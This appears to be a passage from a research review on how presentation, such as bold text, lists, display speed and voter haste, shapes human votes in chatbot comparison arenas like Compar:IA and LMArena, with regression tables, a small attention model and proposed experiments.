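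Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) run the other arena for *SlopBench*, their study of stiff and repetitive AI writing. Visitors see two texts and pick the "sloppier" one, or mark both. The site sets a minimum reading time, checks that visitors are human and limits how often they can vote. It had accepted 1,587 votes when the researchers took their snapshot.

Roongta and colleagues clearly expected some people to click too fast, but they don't give the minimum time or the number of votes that fell below it. Their writing tasks range from ten-word messages to essays of up to 700 words, so any single minimum would be far too long for the messages or far too short for the essays.

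### The same words, shown at once or gradually

A fault on Compar:IA created something close to an experiment on how voters read. In March 2026, the site began storing answers to opening prompts to save money. When another visitor sent the same prompt to the same model, the site chose at random whether to replay a stored answer or have the model write a new one.

The developers meant replays to appear gradually, as new answers do. But the software kept cutting the pauses short, so the median replay took 0.3 seconds to appear, compared with 4.3 seconds for a new answer. In effect, the site randomly showed visitors the text either gradually or all at once.

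Chen and colleagues analysed 1,005 decisive votes from battles in which at least one answer could have been a replay. Replaying an answer lowered its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.4. The 265 stored texts that received decisive votes in both forms won, on average, 57% of those votes when visitors watched the text appear gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once.

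This effect is much larger than any published estimate for formatting. On Compar:IA, one standard deviation more bold text goes with a gain of about four points in an even contest. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because instant display is an all-or-nothing change, but they show that votes can depend heavily on something other than a response's wording.

Compar:IA lets voters attach optional labels to their choice. When the same text appeared all at once, voters were 23.2 percentage points less likely to call it "complete", 12.2 points more likely to call it "superficial" and 7.0 points more likely to call it "incorrect". A voter who had checked the facts should have reached the same verdict on accuracy either way. Some people may pick a label to justify a choice they have already made, but at least some judgments of accuracy on the site seem not to come from checking.

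People describe their own habits more flatteringly. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them AI experts or other technical users, about how they informally try out models, for *From Feelings to Metrics*. Asked what they look for in an answer, 92% chose correctness and 59% clarity. The survey didn't cover voting on an arena. It also recorded what people care about rather than what they do, and someone who sincerely values correctness can still judge it by whether an answer looks right.

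Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the replay result. People may credit an answer with more effort when they can watch it being written, or they may find unfolding text easier to follow and skim a block that appears all at once. The data cannot separate the two explanations, so the result doesn't prove that voters skipped the text.

The size of the penalty is weak evidence of skimming. It was 19 points when the two answers averaged under 300 characters and 48 points when they averaged more than 1,500, which is consistent with people skimming long blocks more than short ones. But when the researchers tested for a steady trend with expected length, the result was also compatible with no trend.

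The prompts were also unusual, because the site could replay an answer only if someone had already sent the same prompt to the same model. Many were short questions or set exercises, and ten prompts accounted for 62% of the qualifying answers. A student repeating a classroom exercise may well read less carefully than someone with a question of their own.

When answers appeared gradually, as they ordinarily do, their speed made no clear difference to votes. Scale AI had found that slower answers tended to win, but slower answers may also be better. Chen and colleagues therefore used days when a model's provider was unusually busy and its answers took longer for reasons unrelated to the prompt. They estimated that doubling the time changed an answer's chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 points. This makes it less likely that Scale AI's voters were rewarding the wait itself.

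### What the records leave out

Chen and colleagues studied time in detail, but they didn't report how long anyone took to vote. Their times come from Compar:IA's server, which starts the clock when it sends a request to a model and stops it when the last piece of the answer arrives. The two-second claim is about what the visitor does after that.

The Compar:IA release that Zilinskas and colleagues used includes the length of each answer and the conversation turn at which the person voted. They caution that the number of turns doesn't show how carefully anyone read. Someone may ask a second question after studying both answers or after glancing at one.

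To measure how long a voter had both complete answers on the screen, a researcher would need to know when the slower answer finished and when the person voted. If a dataset has only the times of the votes, the gap between two votes by the same person gives an upper limit on that time, because it also includes typing the next prompt and waiting for the replies. Many gaps of only a few seconds would be strong evidence of careless voting. Long gaps would not show whether the voter read carefully, since the person may have been doing something else.

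This method would be risky on Arena's older vote log, where two careful readers who share a network address and vote five seconds apart would look like one person who spent only five seconds on the second vote.

Even an exact voting time wouldn't show what a voter read. One voter might spend 30 seconds reading the first answer closely and ignore the second, while another spends the same time skimming the headers of both. Scrolling records would at least show which parts of a long answer appeared on screen, and eye tracking in a laboratory could show where people looked.

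A simpler test would use only the time between when the answers finish and when the person votes. An arena that records this time could estimate the style coefficients separately for fast and slow voters. If people who vote within ten seconds favour lists no more than people who take two minutes, haste probably doesn't explain much of the preference.

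## Why would hurried reading favour visible structure?

Readers can see headers and bold phrases before they read the text, but they have to read it to find a wrong dose or a missing step. Someone who votes early has therefore seen most of the layout but only part of the content. The usual argument that haste favours formatted answers starts from this difference, but it also depends on two further claims, one about how people compare answers and one about what they infer from a tidy one.

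### From a glance to a vote

People in a hurry tend to skim a text rather than read the first half and stop. *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (2024) describes skimming as reading selectively and out of order for the most important information, and proposes that people also skim when they compare texts. Headers and bold phrases give a skimmer obvious places to look.

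Eye tracking supports part of this account. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used webcams to record where 59 paid workers looked while asking language models about topics the workers had chosen. In about half the tasks, workers saw two answers side by side and chose the better one. On average, workers looked more at the early part of an answer than at the rest, and moved through long answers more slowly.

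Some workers barely read the answer, even though every task lasted at least 90 seconds and the researchers had already removed 24 others after checking how much they read and how well they summarised the conversation. Such readers could easily miss an error near the end of a long answer.

The side-by-side display may make layout matter more. Three headers are hard to miss next to a plain paragraph, whereas someone who sees only one answer can compare its layout only with what they are used to. In *compar:IA*, their description of the French arena, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) write that pairwise comparison makes differences in style "more salient" than separate conversations do. They also warn that it may hide qualities that are hard to contrast, such as factual completeness. A reader can notice an omission if the other answer contains the missing point, but only by reading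 both.

A voter short of time may take a tidy layout as a sign that the answer is thorough. Termignon and colleagues suspect that some voters rely on length, tone or formatting, though they acknowledge they can't fully observe how people vote. The replay fault on Compar:IA offers some support, because voters called the same text less complete when it appeared all at once. Presentation can evidently affect how complete an answer seems, but this result doesn't show that headers do.

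### A small model of attention

A simple equation helps to separate two things that haste might do:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(a \cdot c + b \cdot f)$$

Here $c$ is how much better A's content is than B's, and $f$ is how much better A's formatting is. A voter gives attention $a$ to content and weight $b$ to formatting. As before, $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability.

Suppose A is one unit worse than B in content and one unit better in formatting, and the weight on formatting is $b = 0.5$. For a careful voter, whose weight on content is $a = 1$, the sum is $-1 + 0.5 = -0.5$, and A wins 38% of the time. For a hurried voter with $a = 0.2$, the sum is $-0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3$, and A wins 57% of the time despite its worse content.

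The hurried voter likes formatting as much as the careful one does, since $b$ is the same for both. A useful comparison is the case where the two answers are equally well formatted.

| A's chance of winning | Equal formatting | A better formatted |
|---|---|---|
| Careful voter ($a = 1$) | 27% | 38% |
| Hurried voter ($a = 0.2$) | 45% | 57% |

Better formatting adds 11 percentage points with the careful voter and 12 with the hurried one, so its effect hardly changes. The hurried voter's failure to notice that A is worse makes a bigger difference, adding 18 points even when the formatting is equal. Formatting then decides more votes because content decides fewer. In this example, the formatted answer leads once $a$ falls below 0.5.

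Haste could also raise $b$, if voters who haven't read the answers judge them by layout instead. The clearest test would be to show people the same words with and without formatting. The content difference is then zero, so $a$ drops out. If haste doesn't change $b$, the formatted version should win $\sigma(0.5)$, or 62% of the time, however carefully people read. If hurried voters picked it 70% of the time and careful voters 62%, then haste would have raised $b$ from 0.5 to about 0.85.

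In ordinary arena data, a larger style coefficient among hurried voters would also suggest that hurried reading favours visible structure. This evidence would be weaker, because the responses also differ in content and nobody has measured that difference in each battle.

### Do voters care less about bold text in longer conversations?

No arena has published separate style coefficients for fast and slow voters. Zilinskas and colleagues came closest by comparing Compar:IA voters who had sent one message with those who had sent several. About 89% of the battles were single-turn. Voters who exchange several messages with both models have more opportunity to judge what the models say.

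The table shows how the odds of winning change for an answer with one standard deviation more of each feature. The upper part comes from a regression with only the five formatting features, and the lower part from one that also includes length and language.

| Feature | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| **Formatting only** | | |
| Bold | +30.1% | +7.4% |
| Headers | +11.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +9.0% | +7.8% |
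| Code blocks | +5.0% | +0.8% |
| Emoji | +2.4% | +6.0% |
| **With length and language** | | |
| Bold | +15.8% | +3.1% |
| Headers | +8.6% | +3.5% |
| Length | +10.9% | +7.7% |
| Vocabulary variety | +16.2% | +13.7% |

In the regression with formatting only, the extra bold text goes with a 56.5% chance of winning an otherwise even contest after one message and 51.8% after several. The link between winning and vocabulary variety, which a voter can notice only by reading, barely changes. The fair comparison is with the lower figure for bold, which falls from +15.8% to +3.1%.

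If voters rely on layout until they know more about the answers, the effect of bold should shrink in longer conversations but the effect of vocabulary should not, and this is what Zilinskas and colleagues found. Bold's effect also shrank too much for closer attention to content to be the only cause. When a regression doesn't measure content, the formatting coefficient moves towards zero as votes depend more on content. In the example above, with content varying by about one unit and unrelated to formatting, raising $a$ from 0.2 to 1 would lower the estimate of $b$ only from about 0.50 to 0.43, whereas the coefficient for bold on Compar:IA fell by roughly three quarters. So if the comparison reflects attention, $b$ itself probably changed.

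But other features fit this explanation less well. Lists are as visible as bold text, yet their association with winning hardly changes. Emoji are at least as eye-catching, and their association with winning gets stronger. The estimates for individual features are unreliable because the features overlap, but a theory about everything visible at a glance shouldn't depend so heavily on evidence from bold text.

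The measurements may also exaggerate the contrast between bold and vocabulary. Zilinskas and colleagues counted bold phrases across the whole conversation up to the vote, but averaged their measure of vocabulary over short stretches of text. Ten extra bold phrases are much more noticeable in one short answer than across five long ones. If those ten phrases count as the same difference in both cases, the association for bold would shrink in longer conversations even if voters' taste stayed the same, while the association for vocabulary would not. This probably explains only part of the fall for bold, because lists and length are also totalled across the conversation and their associations shrink much less.

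#### Who keeps the conversation going?

Zilinskas and colleagues warn that people choose whether to continue a conversation, so those who vote early may differ in other ways from those who continue. Suppose everyone reads equally carefully but only some people like bold text. Those who like it see a clear winner in the first pair of answers and vote. The others can't decide and ask another question. Bold text would then predict votes less well in longer conversations simply because the people who like it had already voted.

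The subject of the conversation seems to matter less. When Zilinskas and colleagues let the effect of formatting vary by subject, the gap between single-turn and multi-turn battles barely changed.

They also caution that the number of turns doesn't measure attention, and their results suggest that many single-turn voters do read. In single-turn battles, varied vocabulary is associated with winning as strongly as bold text is. Across all battles, the association between varied vocabulary and winning is stronger when the answers are longer than the median (+16.5%) than when they are shorter (+4.5%). If voters skimmed long answers and judged them by their looks, one would expect it to be weaker for long answers. Varied vocabulary may partly reflect specific, informative content, which readers might plausibly reward.

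#### Signalling

Zilinskas and colleagues offer a kinder explanation of the preference for bold text. In educational psychology, "signalling" means using headings, emphasis or pointers to show learners what matters and how the material fits together. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues of 103 studies with 12,201 participants. Signalling helped people remember and apply what they learned, and they reported less mental effort.

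On this account, bold text helps voters find the main points of an answer. It helps most in a single-turn battle, when they know little else about the two models. In later turns, they can also see how each model follows instructions and responds to corrections, so they rely less on the layout.

The meta-analysis doesn't establish that last step. It tested whether signalling helps people less when they already know the subject, and found no such difference. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that knowing a subject is different from having read more of a conversation, so the finding neither contradicts nor supports them. Learning from a lesson is also a different task from choosing between two answers.

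The signalling explanation and the explanation that voters treat layout as a sign of effort predict much the same votes, but they have different implications for whether style control removes quality or bias.

### Experiments that change only the presentation

When LMSYS introduced style control, it cited earlier research as suggesting that people may favour "pretty" answers. Few experiments have tested this by asking people to choose between answers with the same content but different formatting, and two that did gave very different results.

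Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, took 100 short English questions from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4o write each answer both as prose and in a more structured form, typically a list. Three people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, judged each pair, and the majority decided the result.

The reward models that the researchers tested preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time, and the researchers report that people did so at about the same rate. If a majority of people chose the structured answer for around 90% of the questions, and each person decided independently, an individual would have chosen it about 80% of the time.

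These people were probably not in a hurry. Each submission covered one pair, and the researchers expected it to take three to four minutes, including a written reason for the choice. People can therefore strongly prefer lists even without much time pressure. However, the researchers also told participants to pay close attention to "the content and formatting" of the answers. Someone who has to justify choosing between two answers with the same content may well pick the list because its layout is the only difference worth mentioning. GPT-4o also rewrote the text, so the wording of the two versions could differ.

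*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found a much weaker preference. Two people compared 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one with headers, bullets and bold text and the other in plain prose. One person chose the formatted version 63% of the time and the other 50%, or 57% overall. On the same pairs, four of the five AI judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, and the fifth chose it 53% of the time. Soumik concludes that the four have a bias that human readers don't share.

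The human result is too uncertain to support much of a conclusion about people. Its margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, so the true figure could be from 44% to 70%. That range includes both no preference and the 59% that the Compar:IA regression implies for an answer one standard deviation ahead on all five formatting features. One of the two people was Soumik, who knew what the study was about. Soumik excluded a third person who had picked "Response 1" all 30 times.

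The two experiments' results may differ partly because they used different questions. Soumik's wider set of pairs included mathematics, code and creative writing, and the AI judges' preference for markdown was weakest for creative writing. Bharadwaj and colleagues used only single-sentence questions, many of which may suit a list.

Neither experiment varied how long people had, so the effect of haste remains open. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built cleaner pairs by removing only the bold text, list or emoji from formatted answers, with 200 pairs for each feature, but they showed these pairs only to AI judges. The same pairs would be a good way to test people.

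#### What happens when the longer answer is wrong?

An older experiment comes closer to testing the attention model, although it varied length instead of formatting. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways. The answers were long (about 100 words) or short (about 50), and they were either correct or contained planted mistakes of fact, spelling or grammar. A crowd of 377 online workers compared them, and 20 people with at least a master's degree, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged a sample of 200 pairs.

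The crowd rated long answers with several major factual errors at 1,025 on the Elo scale, above short correct answers at 970. The experts rated the long answers at 892 and the short ones at 1,029. If a tie counts as half a win, these ratings imply that the long, wrong answer would beat the short, correct one about 58% of the time with the crowd and 31% with the experts.

The crowd might have favoured the wrong answer because it liked length more or because it noticed errors less. Wu and Aji's ratings let us compare the two explanations.

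| Gap in rating points | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct over major errors, both long | 66 | 270 |
| Correct over major errors, both short | 33 | 197 |
| Long over short, average of six kinds of answer | 93 | 154 |

The crowd penalised errors at most about a quarter as much as the experts did, and gave no more credit for length, perhaps less. This is close to the pattern in the small model, where inattentive voters favour the worse answer because $a$ is low while $b$ is unchanged.

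The experts chose the longer answer least often, and Wu and Aji say this shows the least bias towards length. But some of the longer answers were full of errors, and the experts may have rejected them for that reason.

The experts' figures are rough, since some kinds of answer appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons. The difference between 93 and 154 could easily be chance, but the one between 66 and 270 is less likely to be. Length is also different from formatting, and longer answers probably deserved some of the credit they got for it, since they can say more.

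It's also unclear how far time explains the crowd's tolerance of errors. The workers had to wait 20 seconds before they could submit a choice, which is less than half the time an ordinary adult needs to read two 100-word answers. The experts took about two minutes per pair. But the experts may also have known more, and a reader without that knowledge can miss an error even when reading slowly.

*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) offers some evidence on response time from a different task, in which people guessed which of two texts a human had written. The fastest quarter of responses, made in under 10.6 seconds, were split almost evenly between the two kinds of text, while slower readers leaned towards one of them. This fits the idea that hurried people respond less to what a text says, but people may also have guessed quickly when they couldn't see any difference.

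### Do better models simply structure their answers better?

The main rival explanation is that stronger models may organise their answers better as part of answering well, and voters may reward the quality of those answers. This wouldn't require voters to be hurried or impressed by layout. The correlation of 0.60 between formatting and raw ratings on Compar:IA would be expected if this were true.

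A simple taste for formatting predicts the same thing. The ratings come from votes, so if voters liked bold text for its own sake, models that used a lot of it would get higher ratings. After style control, the correlation falls to 0.46. If style control removed the full effect of formatting, the remaining correlation suggests that people also prefer models that format heavily for other reasons.

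The Compar:IA regression already controls for constant differences between models, so the rival explanation has to rest on differences between answers from the same model. For example, a model might refuse one question in plain text and answer the next with headers.

The small equation can be used to test this version. Suppose voters don't care about formatting, so $b = 0$, but an answer one unit better in formatting tends to be half a unit better in content. A regression without a measure of content would then give a formatting coefficient of about $0.5a$, which is 0.5 for careful voters and 0.1 for hurried ones. Careful voters would appear to like formatting more because they are better at noticing the quality that comes with it.

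If people in longer conversations know the answers better, the association with bold text should therefore be stronger there, but it is much weaker. This is evidence against quality as the whole explanation, though it depends on the same doubtful assumption that more turns mean more attention. Quality could still explain the result if formatting is less closely related to an answer's content later in a conversation.

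Participants in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment preferred lists even though both versions had the same content, which is stronger evidence that formatting has some effect of its own. It is still unknown how much of the arena preference this effect explains, partly because the participants had been told to look at the formatting.

### The randomised test

To tell these explanations apart, an arena could remove the markdown from some answers without changing a word, as Zhang and colleagues did, and show visitors the formatted and plain versions of each answer side by side. A randomly chosen half of the visitors would have plenty of time to read. For the other half, the answers would disappear after, say, ten seconds.

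| If the arena preference comes from | With plenty of time, the formatted version wins | With little time, it wins |
|---|---|---|
| A steady taste for formatting, plus missed errors | More than half | The same share |
| Layout as a substitute for reading | Half, or a little more | A larger share |
| Better content that happens to come with formatting | Half | Half |

Some visitors should also see pairs in which the formatted version contains a planted error, as in Wu and Aji's experiment. If haste makes people miss errors, the flawed version should win more often when time is short, even if their taste for formatting stays the same. Asking visitors afterwards what the answer recommended would help separate signalling from mere appearance. If headers and bold text help readers, people who saw the formatted version should remember more of it.

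Zilinskas and colleagues propose a related test of whether signalling explains the difference they found. If it does, they predict that adding or removing formatting will change votes more in single-turn battles than in longer conversations. The arena would also have to decide at random whether each visitor votes after the first answer or after several, because visitors who choose to continue may differ from those who stop.

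They suggest recording, with consent, how people scroll and how long they spend on each answer. Webcams may not be necessary, because Chang and colleagues found that the mouse follows the eyes fairly closely on medium and long answers, where people have to scroll. It doesn't on short answers, so mouse movements alone would be least informative about the answers people can take in most quickly. Chang and colleagues also randomly told models to use bullet points, and found that knowing of this instruction didn't help predict which answer people preferred. But it couldn't have helped if both models received the same instruction, so the new test should format only one of the two answers.

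A busy site could collect enough votes to test whether haste strengthens the preference for visible structure. It would take about 400 independent votes to distinguish a true preference of 57% from an even split, and about 1,500 in each group to detect that haste raises it from 57% to 62%. Compar:IA had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026.

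## Do the prompts people submit favour structured answers?

Headers and a list suit a week's meal plan but not a reply to "hello". How much formatting affects votes may therefore depend on the prompts, which visitors to the arenas choose themselves.

### What people ask

LMArena published the shares below with its 2025 conversations. They cover only the new interface and count only the first vote of each session, so that a long session weighs no more than a short one.

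| Category | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 37.33% |
| Coding | 25.78% |
| Instruction following | 21.01% |
| Multi-turn | 17.76% |
| Long (over 500 tokens) | 13.46% |
| Creative writing | 11.65% |
| Math | 6.94% |

The shares add up to 134% because the categories overlap. A prompt that contains a long script and a request for three specific corrections probably counts as long, hard, coding and instruction following.

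Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024), in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, call a prompt "hard" if it meets at least six of seven criteria: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. In their examples, "hello" meets none, "what is cake" meets one, and a request for a home-made hydroponic solution for lettuce, with exact amounts of each nutrient, meets six. A hard prompt in this sense is often just a specific, practical question that plenty of models may be able to answer.

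Millions of prompts are too many to label by hand, so Arena gives a language model a checklist for each category and asks whether the prompt fits, as Li, Chiang and colleagues explain in *Chatbot Arena Categories*. For coding, it uses a simpler program that looks for code blocks, commands and the names of programming languages. The program searches the answers as well as the prompt, so a model that replies with a code block can help put the battle in the coding category. This would make it hard to measure how well answers with code blocks do in that category.

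The choice of labelling model also affects the share of prompts in each category. In 2025, LMArena replaced Meta's Llama 3 70B with DeepSeek-V3 after testing both on a sample labelled by four larger models. A prompt counted as belonging to a category if at least two of the four put it there. LMArena published each labeller's accuracy, its precision (the proportion of prompts it put in a category that belonged there) and its recall (the proportion of prompts belonging in a category that it found). Together, these figures imply the share of the sample each labeller put in each category.

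| Category | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 | Four larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 26% | 31% | 41% |
| Instruction following | 28% | 14% | 18% |
| Creative writing | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Math | 13% | 12% | 11% |

Changing the labeller halved the share of prompts labelled as instruction following, even though the prompts themselves had not changed. LMArena gave this as the main reason for the category's fall in 2025. The switch probably also explains part of the rise in hard prompts, which made up only about 20% of the million prompts that Li, Chiang and Dunlap labelled with Llama 3 in 2024. Some of the rise may be real, since the share was already growing under the older labels.

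More than a third of arena prompts count as hard, although people are commonly thought to type mostly simple things. DeepSeek-V3 seems to miss many prompts that the larger models would count as hard. But few prompts are very demanding. In LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, a language model judged from each prompt's wording whether an expert had probably written it, and only 5.5% qualified.

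The prompts in between aren't necessarily simple. A request for the opening of a short story about a man who takes an iPhone back to the 1930s meets only three of the seven criteria, but a good opening isn't easy to write. Average length isn't much help in judging the typical prompt either. LMSYS found an average of 95 tokens per prompt in January 2024, or about 70 words, but a minority of very long prompts could produce that average even if most people typed a single line.

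The subjects lean towards computing. LMArena put about 28% of prompts under software and IT, 25% under writing, literature and language, and 17% under the sciences, though again a prompt could fall under more than one category. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) sorted Chatbot Arena prompts into its own topics and placed 27.43% under engineering and technology. Clarity and accuracy were the most distinctive preferences for prompts in that topic.

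### Greetings and other repeats

Many first-time visitors open with a greeting. To stop these greetings from distorting the ranking, Li and colleagues kept at most 25 copies of each of the most common 0.1% of prompts, which were about 1,000 prompts, mostly greetings in various languages. This removed 8.6% of the votes.

Duplicate prompts seem to have had little effect on which model won, at least in one case. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) examined the model's battles against five leading rivals, in which about 9% of the prompts were duplicates. Removing the duplicates changed Llama 3's win rate against any one rival by at most 1.4 percentage points.

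Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found more repetition in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The paper is mainly about private testing by AI companies, but they also wanted to know whether a company could gain by training on earlier prompts. Several of them worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard and so receives some of the raw prompts. In 197,217 single-turn conversations between November 2024 and April 2025, removing duplicates and near-duplicates cut the number of prompts by 20.14% on average, and by 26.5% in March. Of the December prompts, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January.

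Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. About 75% of each day's prompts were unlike any from an earlier day. Singh and colleagues used a different measure of similarity, so the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable.

Some version of "hi" made up 2.1% of Arena's data. Other repeats came from people who sent the same prompt to one pair of models after another, or who reused a favourite test question. "How many r's are in strawberry" became so popular around an update to GPT-4o in August 2024 that the share of new prompts fell noticeably that week.

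Greetings are unlikely to explain the formatting advantage. Replies to "hi" rarely contain headers or lists, and a battle in which neither answer has formatting adds almost no information about formatting to the regression. If anything, such battles slightly lower the published coefficients, because they shrink the standard deviation that serves as the unit. If a tenth of all battles had no formatting on either side, including them would make both the unit and the coefficient about 5% smaller.

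When a voter asks a test question, such as how many r's a word contains, both models may answer correctly, one in a single line and the other by spelling out the word in a numbered list. The voter then has little besides layout to judge them on.

### Suitable tasks and easy requests

Some tasks suit structure. A comparison of three phones, for example, is easier to use with a heading for each. Some people also ask for structure outright. One instruction-following example from Li and colleagues is a request for a description of dogs that ends with a bulleted list of three care tips, so an answer without the list fails to do what the person asked.

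Easy requests could also favour formatting, even if the task doesn't particularly suit headers or lists, because presentation is more likely to decide the vote when both models give an adequate answer.

The two ideas affect different terms in the equation from the previous section, so the same data may not test both. When a task suits structure, voters give formatting more weight, so $b$ rises. When a request is easy, the difference in content, $c$, shrinks, while $b$ may stay the same.

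Suppose better formatting adds 0.2 to an answer's log-odds of winning. On a difficult request, the better-formatted answer might have worse content that subtracts 1. Formatting then raises its chance of winning from 27% to 31%, so it still usually loses. On an easy request, its worse content might subtract only 0.1. Formatting then raises its chance from 47.5% to 52.5%, making it the favourite. Voters give formatting the same weight in both cases, but it changes the likely winner only on the easy request.

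A style coefficient estimates something close to $b$. Comparing coefficients between tasks can therefore show whether voters reward formatting more on some tasks, but it is much weaker evidence of whether formatting decides more votes on easy requests.

### Which tasks reward formatting?

*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary draft, provides direct evidence that the reward for formatting varies with the request. Caoui analysed English-language votes from LMArena using an economic model of consumer choice that let people's taste for each feature of an answer vary with the meaning of their prompt. Bold text, tables and structured lists added most to an answer's appeal when people wanted information or practical guidance.

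Caoui also found that people tended to prefer more complex language for mathematics and coding but simpler language for practical guidance. The preference for formatting may be part of a wider wish for advice that is easy to follow.

For Compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues estimated the formatting coefficients separately for nine kinds of task. The table shows how the odds of winning change when each feature increases by one standard deviation, controlling for the other formatting features but not for length or language. It lists the tasks from the largest estimate for bold text to the smallest, and an asterisk marks estimates whose 95% interval excludes zero.

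| Task | Bold | Lists | Headers | Emoji | Code blocks | Battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | +38.9%* | −1.6% | −0.7% | −0.2% | −1.5% | 2,618 |
| Summary | +34.7%* | +2.0% | +10.2% | +5.7% | −4.5% | 2,943 |
| Code | +28.1%* | +2.5% | +6.3% | +0.6% | +13.1%* | 9,749 |
| Explanation | +26.7%* | +14.4%* | +7.3%* | +0.9% | −1.0% | 44,870 |
| Ideas | +19.1%* | +3.2% | +13.3%* | −2.1% | +6.4% | 4,408 |
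| Math | +16.3% | +4.7% | +1.5% | +7.2% | +10.3% | 1,472 |
| Writing | +15.1%* | +3.8% | +9.6%* | +11.5%* | −6.1%* | 12,587 |
| List or table | +7.8% | −3.3% | +16.9%* | +13.1%* | +16.8%* | 2,956 |
| Translation | −11.8% | +12.1% | +3.0% | +5.5% | +23.2%* | 2,451 |

The estimated benefit of bold text is largest for requests for advice and summaries. If two answers to a request for advice were otherwise evenly matched, the one with one standard deviation more bold text would have a 58% chance of winning. The estimate for bold text is negative only for translation, and its interval includes zero. Translations probably contain little worth emphasising, so extra bold text may not help.

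The results give less support to the idea that advice and explanations call for lists and headers. Both features are associated with winning when people ask for explanations, but neither is when they ask for advice. When people ask for a list or table, the estimate for lists is slightly negative. Both models presumably supply what the person asked for in those battles, and a list with more items isn't necessarily better.

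Of the formatting features, code blocks have the association with winning that varies most clearly by task. It is positive when people ask for code and negative when they ask for a piece of writing. A code block sets text apart in a fixed-width font, which suits a program but looks odd around a letter. The association is also positive for translation, which is more surprising, though some people may like having the translated text in a box they can copy. Averaging over all tasks hid these differences and showed almost no association.

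These task labels are rough. Zilinskas and colleagues assigned them by searching each opening prompt for French keywords in a fixed order, and they have not validated the labels on these data. About a third of the prompts fell into "other", which the table omits. They also did not correct for testing so many combinations. Even so, 17 of the 45 intervals exclude zero, whereas about two would do so by chance if formatting had no association with winning in any task.

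The order of the tasks is much less certain. If the uncertainty in the main estimate for bold grows in the usual way as the number of battles falls, the interval for advice runs from about +14% to +69%. That range includes the estimates for explanation, writing, code, ideas and summaries, so it would be rash to conclude that bold text matters more for advice than for explanations.

#### Does the subject matter?

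Compar:IA also labels conversations by subject, which is different from task. For example, someone can ask for a summary or translation of a legal document, or for advice about it. Zilinskas and colleagues repeated the analysis for 14 subjects with at least 2,500 battles each, using labels assigned by a language model.

More bold text was associated with winning in all 14 subjects. The estimates range from +15.0% for education to +63.7% for politics and government, compared with +22.3% for all subjects together under the same method. Law (+43.9%) and health (+36.0%) are also near the top. The intervals for three of the smaller subjects include zero, so the exact order again deserves little weight.

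Models may decline more questions about politics, law and health than about other subjects. If the high figures for these three subjects are real, refusals may contribute to them, as in the earlier painkiller example.

#### What about Arena's categories?

LMArena charted its style coefficients by category in 2025 but did not comment on how they differed. The released conversations include formatting counts and category labels, so other researchers could fit the regression separately for categories such as creative writing and mathematics.

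Arena's introduction of style control in 2024 moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini well down both the overall and hard-prompt rankings. Style therefore mattered on hard prompts too, though changes in rank are a poor measure of how strongly voters respond to it.

### Does presentation decide more on easy requests?

Ordinary prompts separate models less than expert ones. In its study of expert prompts, LMArena compared the scores of the top 30 models on three sets of prompts, using the same number of votes for each so that a smaller sample wouldn't create a wider spread by chance. The gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged 56 points for all prompts, 66 for hard prompts and 84 for expert prompts. A model 56 points ahead should win 58% of decisive votes, and one 84 points ahead should win 62%.

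Some pairs of models differ much more on expert prompts than on general ones. In December 2025 data with style control, LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* scores Claude Opus 4.5 at 1,460 and Grok 4.1 at 1,465 on general prompts, which is almost even. On expert prompts, Opus leads by 1,545 to 1,440, which implies it would win about 65% of decisive votes.

This fits the idea that both models often answer an ordinary prompt adequately, but it doesn't show that formatting then decides the vote. Voters might choose almost at random between two equally good answers, or they might prefer different content. People who write expert prompts may also be better at spotting errors, so the wider gaps could come from the voters as much as from the difficulty of their questions.

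In 2024, LMSYS found that Llama 3's win rate against top models fell from the high fifties to the low forties, in percentage terms, as prompts met more of the seven criteria for hardness. The model did best on open-ended writing and brainstorming, and its answers were friendlier and more excitable than its rivals'. This tone may have won votes on prompts that had no right answer. But Llama 3 may instead have been worse at mathematics and logic, and its tone differed only slightly between the battles it won and those it lost.

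If models keep improving, more requests should become easy for them. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, a talk about Arena's data, Gostev (2026) reports that "both are bad" votes between the top 25 models fell from 17–20% before reasoning models to about 12% after OpenAI's o1, and then to about 9%. For expert software prompts, the figure fell from 23.5% in spring 2024 to 13% in early 2026. These figures measure how often both answers disappointed a voter, not how often both were good. Still, the decline makes it plausible that presentation can now decide more votes than it once could.

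LMArena's finding that style coefficients were fairly stable over time doesn't rule this out, because formatting can decide more votes without its coefficient changing. A proper test would need an independent judgment of each answer's content, to check whether a tidier but weaker answer wins more often on easy prompts than on hard ones.

There is direct evidence that voters reward formatting more on some tasks than on others, although the Compar:IA labels are rough and Caoui's results are preliminary. It is plausible that formatting decides more votes on easy requests, but the evidence for this is indirect.

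### How the prompt mix changes the overall figure

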